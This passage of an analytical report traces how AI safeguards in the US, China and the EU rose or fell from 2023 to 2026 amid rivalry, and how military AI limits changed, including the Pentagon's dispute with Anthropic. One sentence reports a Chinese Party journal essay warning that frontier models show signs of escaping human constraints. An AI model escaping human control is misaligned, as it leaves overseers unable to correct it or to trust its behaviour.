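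In the tables below, a safeguard counts as raised if people had more protection after a change than before it, and as lowered if they had less.

### The United States

| Date | Change | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden orders developers of very large models to report their safety tests | Raised |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Lowered |
| May 2025 | Trump signs a law against publishing sexual images without consent, including AI fakes | Raised |
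| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan sets out more than 90 measures | Lowered on balance |
| September 2025 | California requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans | Raised |
| December 2025 | Trump orders federal agencies to fight state AI laws | Would lower them if it worked |
| June 2026 | Trump asks companies to let the government assess frontier models before release | Raised slightly |
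| October 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | No new rule, but more enforcement |

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than models of the time used, had to tell the government, report its safety test results and describe how it was protecting the model from theft. Biden argued that the country could enjoy AI's benefits only by managing its risks, and his officials wanted the United States to lead in writing rules as well as building models.

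Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later, a new order made it federal policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance," so rivalry was part of the official reason. But Trump might well have revoked Biden's order even without a rival. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal it because they said it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and that passage did not mention China. Trump also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders on his first day. China still had its own rules on generative AI, so he was not matching a Chinese retreat.

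The revocation ended a legal duty but not all testing. Companies voluntarily kept giving models to the government's AI Safety Institute, which the administration kept but renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In April 2025 the White House budget office still required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets benefits, before relying on it. Competition with China would explain why the administration dropped a duty on companies, which compete with China, but kept one on agencies, which don't. A general dislike of regulating business would also explain it.

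At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and complained that European laws burdened American companies. The speech signaled to allies that Washington might treat strict rules as hostile, though it changed no American rule.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, gave competition as the main reason for its proposals. It proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules and removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risks. It also called for government tests of frontier models for national security risks, more research into how models work, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. Officials could defend these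 safeguards as part of competing with China, which may be why the plan included them despite its hostility to regulation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first loosened its approach to AI and then tightened it. In December 2025, citing the Action Plan, it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. In the summer of 2026 it began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had first reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry came amid scrutiny of previously non-public AI security incidents, according to Walker (2026), in *AI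 safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

The US government's decision to investigate two of its leading AI companies suggests that it cares about more than speed, though the investigation may end without any penalty or new duty. Trump's June 2026 order on assessing frontier models also suggests this, although companies can decline to take part. Visible incidents at home seem to have influenced the administration in 2026 more than anything China did.

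### State laws and the attempts to override them

The largest American fight over AI rules has been between Washington and the states. Congress can override state laws by passing its own law on the same subject, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders looked for another way to pass a ban that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed again.

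Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In his order of 11 December 2025, he described the country as in a race with adversaries for supremacy and argued that fifty different sets of rules would hold American companies back. The second reason does not depend on China, since a company that sells in every state dislikes varied rules whoever its competitors are. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order set up a team of government lawyers to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding.

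States kept regulating AI after Trump warned them not to in December 2025. Within days of the warning, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which gives large developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

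California's law, SB 53, is the most important one for frontier models. It took effect in January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as Biden's order. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, so California now has a rule, but a weaker one than its legislature first passed.

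Some states also retreated. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, then postponed its start date in 2025. Businesses had complained about the cost, and the governor had signed the law with misgivings. The delay resembles the old competition between states for companies more than a contest with China.

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise in the US House. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, and quoted a safety group's objection that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the bill would also require twice-yearly audits of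 OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The bill's effect on safeguards would depend on where a person lives, because Californians would lose some state protections in exchange for the audits, while people in states without AI laws would gain the audits without losing any protections.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected members to want heavier regulation but noted that any bill would have to survive Trump's veto. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, which favours light rules, saw this as a chance for a narrow law. A Democratic Congress also makes Trump less likely to get a simple ban on state AI laws. Divided power helped to prevent regulation in Friedberg's account of the Cold War, but for now it is helping to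 keep AI regulation in place.

### China

| Date | Change | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Rules on public generative AI services take effect | Raised, but by less than the draft proposed |
| May 2025 | The government leaves a general AI law out of its yearly legislative plan | Delayed |
| July 2025 | China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan | No binding duty |
| September 2025 | Rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect | Raised |
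| January 2026 | Changes to the Cybersecurity Law bring in AI | Raised slightly |
| November 2026 | The planning agency promises to speed up a general AI law | None yet |

Chinese regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version that July. Besides dropping the general licensing requirement, they made several changes:

- The draft covered research and development. The final rules apply only to services that companies offer to the public in China.
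- The draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate. The final rules ask them to take effective steps to improve it.
- If a model produced banned content, the draft gave the company three months to retrain it. The final rules set no deadline.
- The draft required companies to collect users' real names. The final rules leave this out.
- The draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final rules refer to penalties in other laws.

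Some of these changes did not make people less safe. No developer can guarantee that everything in a huge collection of text is true, and a chatbot that does not ask for a name is better for privacy. The narrower scope probably matters most, because a company can now train and test a powerful model in private without any duty under these rules.

Chinese officials described the final rules as a balance between development and security. The timing fits a fear of falling behind, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT eight months earlier and the United States had restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. But China's economy was also weak after the pandemic, and companies and scholars had criticised the draft as impractical. Beijing was not reacting to American deregulation, since Biden issued his AI order three months after the final rules came out.

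China's general AI law is a more likely example of a safeguard lost to the race. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft of the law, but the plan for 2025 did not. That plan came out four months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order and DeepSeek released a model that impressed people worldwide, when Chinese officials had reasons not to burden their own developers. The government may also have left the law out because China usually regulates new technology through narrow rules that ministries can revise quickly, and because Chinese scholars disagreed about what a general law should contain.

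China has continued to write narrow AI rules, none of which does much to slow the training of frontier models. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video that could mislead people, and to embed a second, hidden label in the file's data. Regulators cited the spread of false content. In December 2025, the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require a person to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. Changes to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general commitment to monitor AI risks and strengthen safety supervision.

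In 2026 Chinese officials returned to the idea of a general AI law. The justice minister, He Rong, promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on the law itself (IT之家, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). One of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, repeated the promise in a speech on 3 November and added that China would set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin noted in its report on the speech, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

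Three promises in eight months show interest in a law but slow progress towards one. The agency's job is to promote economic growth, and Wang also promised laws to secure the supply of data, computing power and algorithms. A law written with those aims could help developers at least as much as it restrains them.

That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay isn't binding, but officials who want strict testing can now cite it. If the promised law doesn't cover frontier models, that will suggest the essay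 was mainly for show.

### The European Union

The main rivals are the United States and China, but the European Union also matters because its market is large enough to raise standards elsewhere and its leaders worry about falling behind both.

| Date | Change | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with duties starting in stages | Raised |
| February 2025 | Bans on social scoring and several other uses begin | Raised |
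| February 2025 | The European Commission announces that it will withdraw a proposed law on liability for AI | Proposed safeguard lost |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Raised |
| June 2026 | The EU postpones its rules on high-risk systems | Lowered for 12 to 16 months |
| December 2026 | A ban begins on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without consent | Raised |

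The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few and sets requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" ones, including choosing job applicants and helping police assess evidence. The European Commission's *AI Act* presents the law as a way to address AI's risks and give Europe a leading role in the world. The law's supporters hoped it would start a race to the top.

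The EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems sold on their own, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council's announcement of the change, called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union." The delay took away protections that would already have applied to someone who lost a job in September 2026 because of a badly tested hiring system. Some effects will last longer than 16 months, because the Act generally covers a high-risk system already on sale before the deadline only if the maker later changes its design significantly.

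One cause of the delay, unrelated to rivalry, was that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the detailed technical standards companies were supposed to follow. Only one of these standards was out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing on the law. It would have been difficult to enforce duties on time without explaining how to meet them. But late standards don't explain why the same amendment also took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and told the Commission to help some companies comply at the lowest possible cost.

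The wish to compete explains those parts better. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the EU's many technology rules in a report on its weak competitiveness. Two months later, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution." Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, put 2024 AI investment at €19 billion in the EU and $109 billion in the United States, and described the proposed delay as a significant retreat caused by American pressure and Chinese competition. Fattahi also doubted that easier rules would fix Europe's lack of investment and loss of skilled people. If so, the delay could weaken people's protection without making European companies much stronger.

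The United States did press Europe to weaken its rules, though after Europe had begun to change course. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reported intense pressure from the US government and large technology companies. According to PYMNTS, Trump had threatened heavy tariffs on countries whose technology rules he thought discriminated against American firms. Such a threat, from an ally that wants to sell its products, can lower standards even where competition driven by fear of what a rival will build would not. In the second table of payoffs, a state whose rival kept its safeguard got 2 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. If a tariff reduces the payoff for keeping the safeguard by 1.5, to 0.5, the state does better by dropping it.

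EU officials deny that they are retreating. "Simplification is not deregulation," one said (Reuters, *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*, 2025). Some critics of the law partly agree. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and complained that the EU had gained time without fixing the law's excessive requirements for high-risk systems.

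The strongest evidence against a European race to the bottom is that Europe did not delay the rules most closely tied to the contest over frontier AI. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. If Europe had delayed its rules on hiring software and lifts for fear of losing the AI race, one would expect it to have postponed the rules on powerful models instead. It may have kept those on schedule partly because most of the companies concerned are American.

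These rules may also raise standards beyond Europe, as California's car rules did beyond California. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the rules, while Meta refused. So the largest American developers still had some duties after Washington dropped its reporting requirement.

The amendment strengthened some safeguards. It banned AI tools that create images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. It also gave companies three months instead of six to start marking AI-generated content. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* linked the ban to a scandal over such images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

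### Rules that protect people and rules that protect governments

China looks stricter than the United States partly because its rules treat criticism of the government as a danger. Under the 2023 rules, a service needs a security assessment if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The ability to help someone build a weapon does not trigger an assessment. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use would not need one either.

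A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk for the assessments to cover. Eight, ranging from subversion and separatism to violence and pornography, come under "core socialist values," and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others involve business secrets, copyright, privacy and people's health or reputation. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. To pass, a chatbot may therefore have to avoid both insulting minorities and discussing the 1989 massacre near Tiananmen Square.

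China's AI rules give users some real protection, even leaving aside those that shield the Party. Labels help people recognise fakes, though hidden labels may also help police trace who made a video. Companies have duties to protect personal data and to prevent children from becoming addicted. But China does not legally require companies to test frontier models for catastrophic risks. It introduced a voluntary safety framework in September 2024, and 17 Chinese companies made safety commitments that December. California and the EU have stronger laws on this kind of safeguard.

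The US government has also taken an interest in what models say about politics. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and free of ideological bias, by which he mainly meant left-wing ideas about race and sex. The Action Plan also directed the government to examine Chinese models for signs of Communist Party influence. Trump's order is much weaker than the Chinese rules because it applies only to models the government buys, and companies can sell other versions to everyone else. But it doesn't protect citizens from any obvious harm, and it gives developers a financial reason to care what the administration thinks of their chatbots' answers.

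Some of the rules the EU has postponed would protect people from their own governments. The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI that border guards, police and courts use. Most complaints about the Act came from companies, but public authorities also gained another 16 months before these duties apply.

### International promises

The main powers have moved further apart in international statements than in their domestic laws. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the first and China the second, and each supported the other's. These texts are not binding, but they show that the rivals could still agree in public that AI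 needed rules.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement calling for open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. Vice President Vance's speech made it fairly clear that the United States objected to international regulation. Britain said the statement was not practical enough on global governance and did too little on national security. Since Britain wanted more done about at least one kind of danger, its refusal does not fit a race to the bottom. The statement contained no tests, inspections or deadlines, so the refusals to sign removed little protection.

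The host country was not simply resisting American pressure either, since President Emmanuel Macron had promised simpler European rules and announced €109 billion of AI investment in France the day before Vance spoke.

China used this opportunity to issue its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, alongside the proposal for a world AI organisation. The plan called for international cooperation on testing, safety standards and help for poorer countries. Xinhua's *China accelerates establishment of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Beijing was speeding up work on the organisation. By November, China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Only 29 of these cover general matters such as data governance and security, while the other 49 cover particular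 uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. Much of this work makes Chinese products easier to sell and should not count as raising safeguards.

The United States continued to resist international oversight, but not every joint statement. In February 2026, when the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Later that month, both the United States and China endorsed a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries. It was voluntary and did not mention any binding limits. Washington's objection seems to be to bodies that might one day constrain it, and a panel that only writes reports was apparently already too close to that. (Trump and Xi also discussed AI directly in 2026.)

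### A decline on one side

The record fits a decline in US regulation better than a decline in both the United States and China. Between January and December 2025, the US federal government removed its main duty on frontier developers and tried to remove the duties imposed by states. China had not repealed its own rules beforehand and did not do so in response. If the two countries had been copying each other's cuts, Chinese companies would have fewer duties by now.

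The United States and China also differ less on AI rules than their speeches suggest. American states tightened their laws while the federal government loosened its own, and from mid-2026 federal officials began to scrutinize frontier models more closely. China praised AI safety abroad but did not require frontier testing at home. An American frontier developer that operates in California and sells in Europe probably has more legal duties to guard against catastrophe than a Chinese developer that operates only in China. The Chinese developer has far more duties concerning what its chatbot may say.

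All three powers have held back their broadest AI rules. The United States has no general federal AI law, China has repeatedly postponed one, and Europe has delayed the largest part of the one it passed. Meanwhile, all three have acted against fakes and other narrow harms, which voters easily understand and which can be regulated with little burden on frontier developers. This looks more like regulatory chill than a race to the bottom, because governments are delaying rules or failing to pass them rather than removing them.

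A broad law offends more companies and takes longer to write than a narrow one, even in a country with no rival. These difficulties seem to explain the pattern about as well as rivalry does. Rivalry probably made American officials more willing to drop rules and gave European and Chinese officials another reason to wait. The clearest case in which it could have been decisive is China's general law in 2025, but the documents that would show whether it was are not public.

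## Limits on military AI under rivalry

The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems, and China's rules on generative AI cover only services for the public. Armed forces therefore write most of their own limits on AI, and they have stronger reasons than civilian regulators to fear a rival without such limits. A navy that waits too long for an officer's approval can lose a ship, which is a more serious loss than the customers a company may lose by testing its chatbot for an extra month.

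### Why military restraint is hard to keep

If 20 missiles approach a warship at 300 metres per second and its radar detects them 30 kilometres away, the crew has 100 seconds to respond. An officer who takes 10 seconds to approve each shot can approve only ten before the missiles arrive. For this reason, navies have given some defensive weapons an automatic mode for decades. The argument for automatic fire is much weaker for an attack on a fuel depot, because an officer can take ten minutes to review the strike without losing the target.

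Jamming has a similar effect. When an enemy cuts the radio link to a drone, its operator can no longer approve anything, so the drone must abort its mission or continue without the operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, which can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. That June, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could finish an attack after losing contact, although operators had picked the targets. Both countries were responding to the war between them, so armies can give up human control without any race between the United States and China.

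Secrecy makes it hard to know what limits a rival has accepted on its military AI. The American arms maker Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. That restraint consists of software settings and orders, so a Chinese officer who captured an Altius could not tell from the hardware how American troops would use others. As in the assurance game, an army that cannot check whether its rival has kept a restraint has less reason to keep its own.

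Finally, a military mistake may kill foreigners, who cannot vote against the officials responsible. In the payoff tables, a safeguard's value to a state, *v*, includes only the harm that its government cares about, so it may omit some of the harm to foreigners. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly identified as a military site. American forces were using AI to help find targets, though it is unclear whether AI contributed to this mistake.

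### What the American directive requires

The main American limit is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over both. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this approval.

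Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a clause that lets officials waive the review for "urgent military need," which is when pressure from rivals is greatest. It also noted that by 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In 2023 the Pentagon would not tell reporters which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

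The directive also does not define an appropriate level of judgment. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the situation. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a group of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human had always been "in the loop," but the directive does not require an operator to approve each attack. If American operators always approve each attack, they do so by custom, which commanders could change without announcing it.

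### Two international promises

In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its working life and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed that passage before reissuing the declaration in November 2023.

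Because the declaration is voluntary, a government can ignore it without withdrawing. At a later summit on military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China declined. The United States had endorsed similar texts at the two earlier summits, and China had endorsed the first. Reuters reported that the Dutch defence minister compared the governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves.

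President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree to any inspections. Neither side gave up much, since each government has good reason to keep its own machines from starting a nuclear war whatever its rival does. The promise also left both free to use AI to interpret warnings of an attack or suggest targets.

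Neither government appears to have renounced the Lima statement, but the United States has withdrawn part of the domestic policy that supported it. Rules accompanying NSM-25, a Biden memorandum of October 2024, forbade agencies to remove humans from nuclear decisions. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June 2026. The rescission does not mean that he wants automatic launches, and Congress had separately adopted a policy in December 2024 that the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

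### What Chinese officers and diplomats have written

The People's Liberation Army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" war, in which AI shapes everything from planning to combat. Some Chinese military writers have predicted a battlefield "singularity," when fighting becomes too fast for human minds and armies have to leave more decisions to machines. In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker Norinco, expected autonomous weapons to be common by 2025.

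Other Chinese experts are less confident. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles in 2024 and found defence experts who thought the PLA lacked the data, sensors and testing methods to use AI well. Such articles show what officers and engineers discuss but do not reveal the PLA's orders. China has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell which limits it might have dropped.

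In a 2021 position paper, China urged major powers to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. But in a paper submitted to UN talks in 2022, it defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without any human involvement, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that its operators could switch off would fall outside this definition. Few commanders would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China would give up little by banning it.

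### "Speed wins"

In a memorandum on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth set a new AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and instructed the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend.

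Several of his orders put this into practice:

- Troops should get the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- Managers of seven leading projects must report every month on how fast they are deploying AI. One project develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution."
- Officials should treat obstacles, including some testing and certification, as they would in wartime. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
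- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use."

This is the clearest official statement that the United States should accept more risk for the sake of a race. Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a statute, so the board's power might extend to it, although the directive has its own waiver procedure. Hegseth wrote of adversaries and an "AI arms race" but did not name a rival country or say what evidence had convinced him that delay was the greater danger.

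The Pentagon also asked to cut its testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025, before he wrote the AI strategy, and defended the cut as a way to save money and remove duplication. Rivalry is therefore not the only explanation for weaker testing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

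The "any lawful use" order led to a public dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon was using on classified networks. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow "all lawful purposes."

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable for them and offered to help with research. On surveillance, he argued that the law did not yet account for what AI can do. Agencies may legally buy data on Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone, which a promise to obey the law would not have prevented.

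The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The agreement allowed lawful use in general, but OpenAI said it also contained limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The war with Iran began on 28 February. NOTUS reported that the Pentagon still used Anthropic's model, Claude, to help organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

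In March the Pentagon formalized the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

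The government cited China in its public case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS News in February that the military had to prepare for what China was doing and would not promise a company in writing to limit its own defence. But the argument that won in September did not depend on China, since even an army with no rival in AI might object to a supplier that could change or restrict its software.

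The punishment of Anthropic is also hard to explain by fear of falling behind China. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations), Horowitz asks how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. A government worried mainly about China could have kept Claude for the many uses that Anthropic allowed. Rivalry probably made Pentagon officials less willing to accept limits, but they seem to have cared more about who sets those limits.

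### Trump's memorandum and the bill in Congress

Trump turned the Pentagon's demands into wider policy on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He complained in it that competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties," but named no country and gave no evidence. He used the contrast to justify faster adoption and to present American methods as more moral, so he could not openly abandon human oversight without resembling the competitors he criticised.

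The memorandum contains safeguards as well as orders to speed up. Military AI must be reliable and controllable, agencies must test it, and they may not use it for unlawful surveillance. Suppliers must not be able to disable or alter a system without the government's approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Horowitz sees more continuity than change, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to apply the rules.

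Trump also ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Horowitz thought the directive was due for an update anyway, so the order alone is not evidence of a weaker rule.

Congress may write the limits into law, which would prevent Hegseth's board from waiving them. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would make human judgment and the existing weapon reviews statutory requirements. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets.

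The Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, so its Republican and Democratic members evidently thought the country could compete with these rules in place. The House version left much more to the Pentagon's discretion. The committee released a negotiated text on 8 December, before final passage (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The rules would protect people far better if the final law kept the Senate's specific requirements.

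### A new command and the talks in Geneva

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he justified it mainly by the lessons of Ukraine and advances in drone warfare and AI targeting. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

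The danger is that an organisation whose purpose is rapid adoption will also decide how much caution is enough. Buying more drones does not in itself weaken safeguards, and a single command could make testing more consistent.

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013. The UN secretary-general wanted a binding treaty by 2026. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed instead to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft them, without settling whether they would be binding. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so either country can block a text.

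American and Russian resistance to limits on autonomous weapons can be explained without competition with China. Russia is using autonomous drones in a war it is fighting now. The United States opposed a binding treaty under Biden, and its position hardened under Trump. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 but joined Russia in voting against the next one in 2025.

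### Whether armies will demand reliable weapons anyway

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new directive because he trusted the military to put reliability first. Soldiers do have strong reasons to want weapons that work. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. The losses led to investigations and changes in how crews used the system. Commanders also dislike weapons they cannot control. If safety helps win battles, an army should keep its safeguards even if its rival drops them.

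This reasoning is strongest when failures are frequent, visible and harmful to the army's own side. It is weaker when they harm foreign civilians. In NSPM-11, Trump defined reliability as the ability to perform as required under given conditions. A missile that hits the building on its target list meets that definition even if the list is out of date and the building is now a school.

Rare failures are also hard to find quickly. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 1,000 a day for a month. The Department of War wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and each new model may fail in ways the last one did not. A manager whose monthly report measures speed has little reason to ask for more time,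 especially if a failure is likely to appear only after the manager has changed jobs.

Anthropic set limits on both autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Better engineering could eventually make autonomous weapons reliable enough to answer Amodei's objection to them. But mass surveillance becomes more intrusive as the software improves, so only a legal limit could answer his objection to it.

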